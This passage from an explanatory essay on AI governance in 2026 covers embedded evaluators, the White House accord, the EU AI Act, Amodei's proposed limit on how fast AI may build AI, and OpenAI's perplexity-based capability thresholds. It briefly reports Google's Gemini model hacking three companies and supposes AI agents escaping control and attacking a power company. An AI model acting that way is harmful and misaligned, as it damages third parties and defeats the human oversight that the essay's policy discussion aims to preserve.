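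Embedded AI evaluators have no such power, because the developer invites them, decides what to show them and can ask them to leave. METR's stay at Anthropic still produced the best public evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and evidence that the company's own report had understated the speedup. Embedding evaluators helps people see what is happening, but it doesn't let anyone outside the company correct what they see. Altman promised to match the arrangement, and OpenAI signed its own agreements in November, but the practice is too new to show whether a company would keep evaluators who embarrassed it in a bad year.

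### An accord and a refusal

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Amodei says the accord also encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

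The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It required little change from the signatories, because several of them already did much of what it describes. Its best feature is that it was signed so widely. A company that hires an outside auditor to keep its promise to the president has less reason to fear that its rivals are avoiding the expense, because they made the same promise.

American policy of this kind has not lasted well. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In the week Trump signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He could still use the accord to hold companies to better internal practices, but he is therefore unlikely to use it to limit how capable their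 models become.

His refusal is evidence that the pace of AI progress in late 2026 was partly a political decision, even if the people who made it described it as keeping up with China. The US government could have slowed most leading developers by law, and a different president might have done so.

China agreed to talks with the United States that same month. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. A reporting channel costs almost nothing, and it could prevent a disaster if, for instance, an American company's AI agents got out of control and attacked a Chinese power company, and Beijing took it for an act of war. But the channel works only if both governments respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter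 shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The United States and China reached a narrow agreement about the direction of AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They were probably able to agree because neither side gave up anything it wanted.

### Laws with penalties

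The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials the power to act. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

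A fine of that size could change the payoffs in a race. But the Commission's power is over sales in Europe, and a company could train a model in Texas and use it for its own research for a year before offering it to Europeans. Amodei's worry about AI building AI concerns that period of internal use. The Act does cover some of a model's development, but European officials would find it hard to inspect a system that its developer had not yet offered in Europe.

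European politicians also softened the AI Act before all of it applied. In July 2026 they postponed its duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Companies had complained that they weren't ready, and the technical standards were late. The delay weakens the Act as evidence of public control over AI.

In the United States, state governments have acted while Congress has debated. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report critical safety incidents and to protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company that sells that much about every ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

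These laws rely on disclosure, and events in 2026 showed why it has to be mandatory. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the year's break-ins. Google revealed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. But California's definition of a critical incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it might not have covered a case like this.

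The states' laws may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a group to challenge state AI laws in court. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any federal law that would broadly override state laws.

### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law of his own. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government, or testers it licensed, could block a model they judged too dangerous. The law would also require embedded evaluators and make companies reach safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

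His most original proposal is to limit how fast companies can use AI to build more AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Such a delay has more effect when development is faster. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each model with the help of the last. With the wait, each model would take 180 to 210 days. If AI later cut the development time to 10 days, each model would take 70 to 100 days with the wait, so the company would produce four or five models a year instead of 36. People would still have two or three months to examine each one.

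The rule has a gap, because a company could keep using the older model to help build the successor while it waited, losing only the extra help the new model could give. The law would also have to define "use", because an engineer who asks the new model to fix a bug in her training code is, in a small way, using it to build its successor.

Critics criticized the plan as too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it a step in the right direction but thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so he expects that an agreement with China will be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and restart slowly if negotiations failed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie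 Sanders want to go further and ban superintelligence permanently.

Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He and Lifland disagree mostly about how long safety research would take. If it takes a year or two, the United States could slow down for that long without losing its lead, but if it takes ten years, American law alone won't be enough.

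### OpenAI's limit

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, which has two principles. First, there should be limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing a capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what the model does.

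The first principle is unusual because it would limit the direction of AI progress even if alignment succeeded, much as bans on cloning babies would still apply if the procedure became safe. Most safety rules would let a company build anything it could show to be safe. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

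OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) was more definite. It raised the possibility of capping how much frontier AI could improve each year, and said the world would probably need an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the authority to audit the largest projects and restrict what they deployed. The 2026 proposal is better on what to measure but doesn't include an inspectorate.

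### How perplexity works

OpenAI wants to set the thresholds using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. For example, a model might read the line of code "return total / count" one piece at a time, assigning a probability to each piece before seeing it.

| Piece that follows | Probability the model gave it | Surprise (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
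| return | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| total | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| / | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| count | 0.625 | 0.47 |
| **Average** | | **0.69** |

The number in the last column is higher when the model gave the piece a lower probability. The average, 0.69, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*^0.69, or about 2, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between two equally likely pieces.

Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If he used natural logarithms, as is usual, they translate like this:

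| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce new mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where he expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small steps on this scale have come with large changes in what the models can do. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. At about 0.76, OpenAI's model started solving mathematical problems that had been open for years. Pachocki thinks these abilities come from prediction and that the later stages of training bring them out.

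Unlike the limits on computing power that regulators have used until now, a limit on perplexity still works when training becomes more efficient. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, the old limit no longer stops anyone, but the model's perplexity is the same. This is true whether people or AI systems did the research.

### Why the score could mislead

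Prediction is only part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning in writing makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, though people who used both could tell that GPT-5.2 was much better. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of that progress, and companies near the limit would have had a strong incentive to focus on training that improves models without lowering perplexity.

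Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because companies cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one cuts the page into 100 pieces and the other into 50, their log-perplexities will be 0.8 and 1.6. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggests dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would give both models the same score. Microsoft was able to publish a comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses the same pieces as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the same test text.

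That text is OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement without permission. A model could also score well partly because it had trained on a lot of similar code. Companies want their models to do well on ordinary benchmarks, but a company close to a legal limit would want its model to score worse. It could leave similar code out of the training data, which would lower the score more than the model's general ability.

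Nobody knows the lowest possible score, either. Some text is impossible to predict, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so even a perfect model would make some errors. If the lowest possible score is 0.6, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal step from 0.70 to 0.62 removes four fifths. If it is 0.3, that second step removes only a fifth. The same limit could therefore be cautious or reckless, depending on the lowest possible score.

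PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. A model that predicts how people write will also predict their mistakes.

A more basic problem is that perplexity compares models with one another, while OpenAI's first principle compares them with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next piece of ordinary text and found them worse at it than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI surpassed people years ago without anyone losing control of it. Regulators could still use perplexity to set a limit that models may not pass until monitoring improves, which is the first use OpenAI proposes for it, but they could not use it to measure how far a model has surpassed people.

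### A limit with no number

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit, or say who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. PYMNTS adds that Pachocki set no date. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes called the whole proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits."

Altman partly concedes the point. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he called it a "high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot." OpenAI can't set a limit for its rivals, and a number it chose alone would look self-serving, but it could have promised, for example, not to use any model below 0.70 until an outside group confirmed that people could monitor it. That would have been a small, checkable commitment of the kind Berg's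 colleagues made, and it would have required OpenAI to give something up.

OpenAI did accept the disadvantage of one part of the proposal by publishing scores that let competitors see how far ahead it is. Microsoft followed within days. Ajeya Cotra of METR urged other companies to do the same, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic in particular. He also recognized that Anthropic might have to wait, because American securities law makes it risky for a company to publish important new figures in the weeks after it lists its shares. Anthropic's quiet period ran until 14 December.

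### Who has a say?

Almost all the changes that took effect in 2026 came from a few executives. Amodei delayed a model, and OpenAI stopped its training twice. They didn't need anyone's approval, so they could also reverse these decisions in a week. Altman, who is currently one of the few people with this control, said in an August interview that he worried a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI and society would lose its voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

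Executives are not entirely free. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had been set up to put the mission ahead of investors, but staff and a large investor together were stronger. The same staff could presumably force a slowdown if they wanted one as badly, but many of them own shares that a slowdown would make less valuable.

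Investors mostly influence the direction of AI by choosing what to fund, and since Anthropic's listing they can also sue if they think a company misled them. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to promise as little as possible about slowing down, which may be why Anthropic's prospectus sounds so much more guarded than its chief executive.

The public has the least say. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they suggest no vote, assembly or agency to make that decision. Kasy's citizens' panels would be one way to do it. Avijit Ghosh, who works on AI policy at Hugging Face, made a more modest proposal at the panel that Harvard Gazette covered. He warned against letting 20 chosen organisations do all the evaluating. He would let anyone report a fault in a model, and suggested that the government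 could protect a company from liability if it fixed the fault within 60 days.

American drivers already have a similar system. Anyone can report a dangerous car to the federal road safety agency, and enough reports can lead to a recall. Public reporting on AI would work for faults that users notice, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but it would do little about unreleased models, which the public never sees.

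### What people tell pollsters

Polls suggest that most Americans would choose a slower pace of AI development than the current one. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Only 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Future of Life Institute survey that year, 64 percent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proved safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, so its figure warrants more caution than Gallup's.

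People want influence over AI as well as limits on how fast it develops. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that 55 percent of American adults and 57 percent of the AI experts it surveyed wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

These surveys came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have made people more worried, and before AI's new results in mathematics, which may have impressed them. The questions also understated the drawbacks of slowing down. Gallup mentioned slower development but not the benefits it might delay, such as the treatments Amodei hopes for. A harder question would be whether people would accept a cancer drug arriving two years later in exchange for two more years of safety research. Many might still say yes, but a government planning to slow AI down on their behalf would want to know how many.
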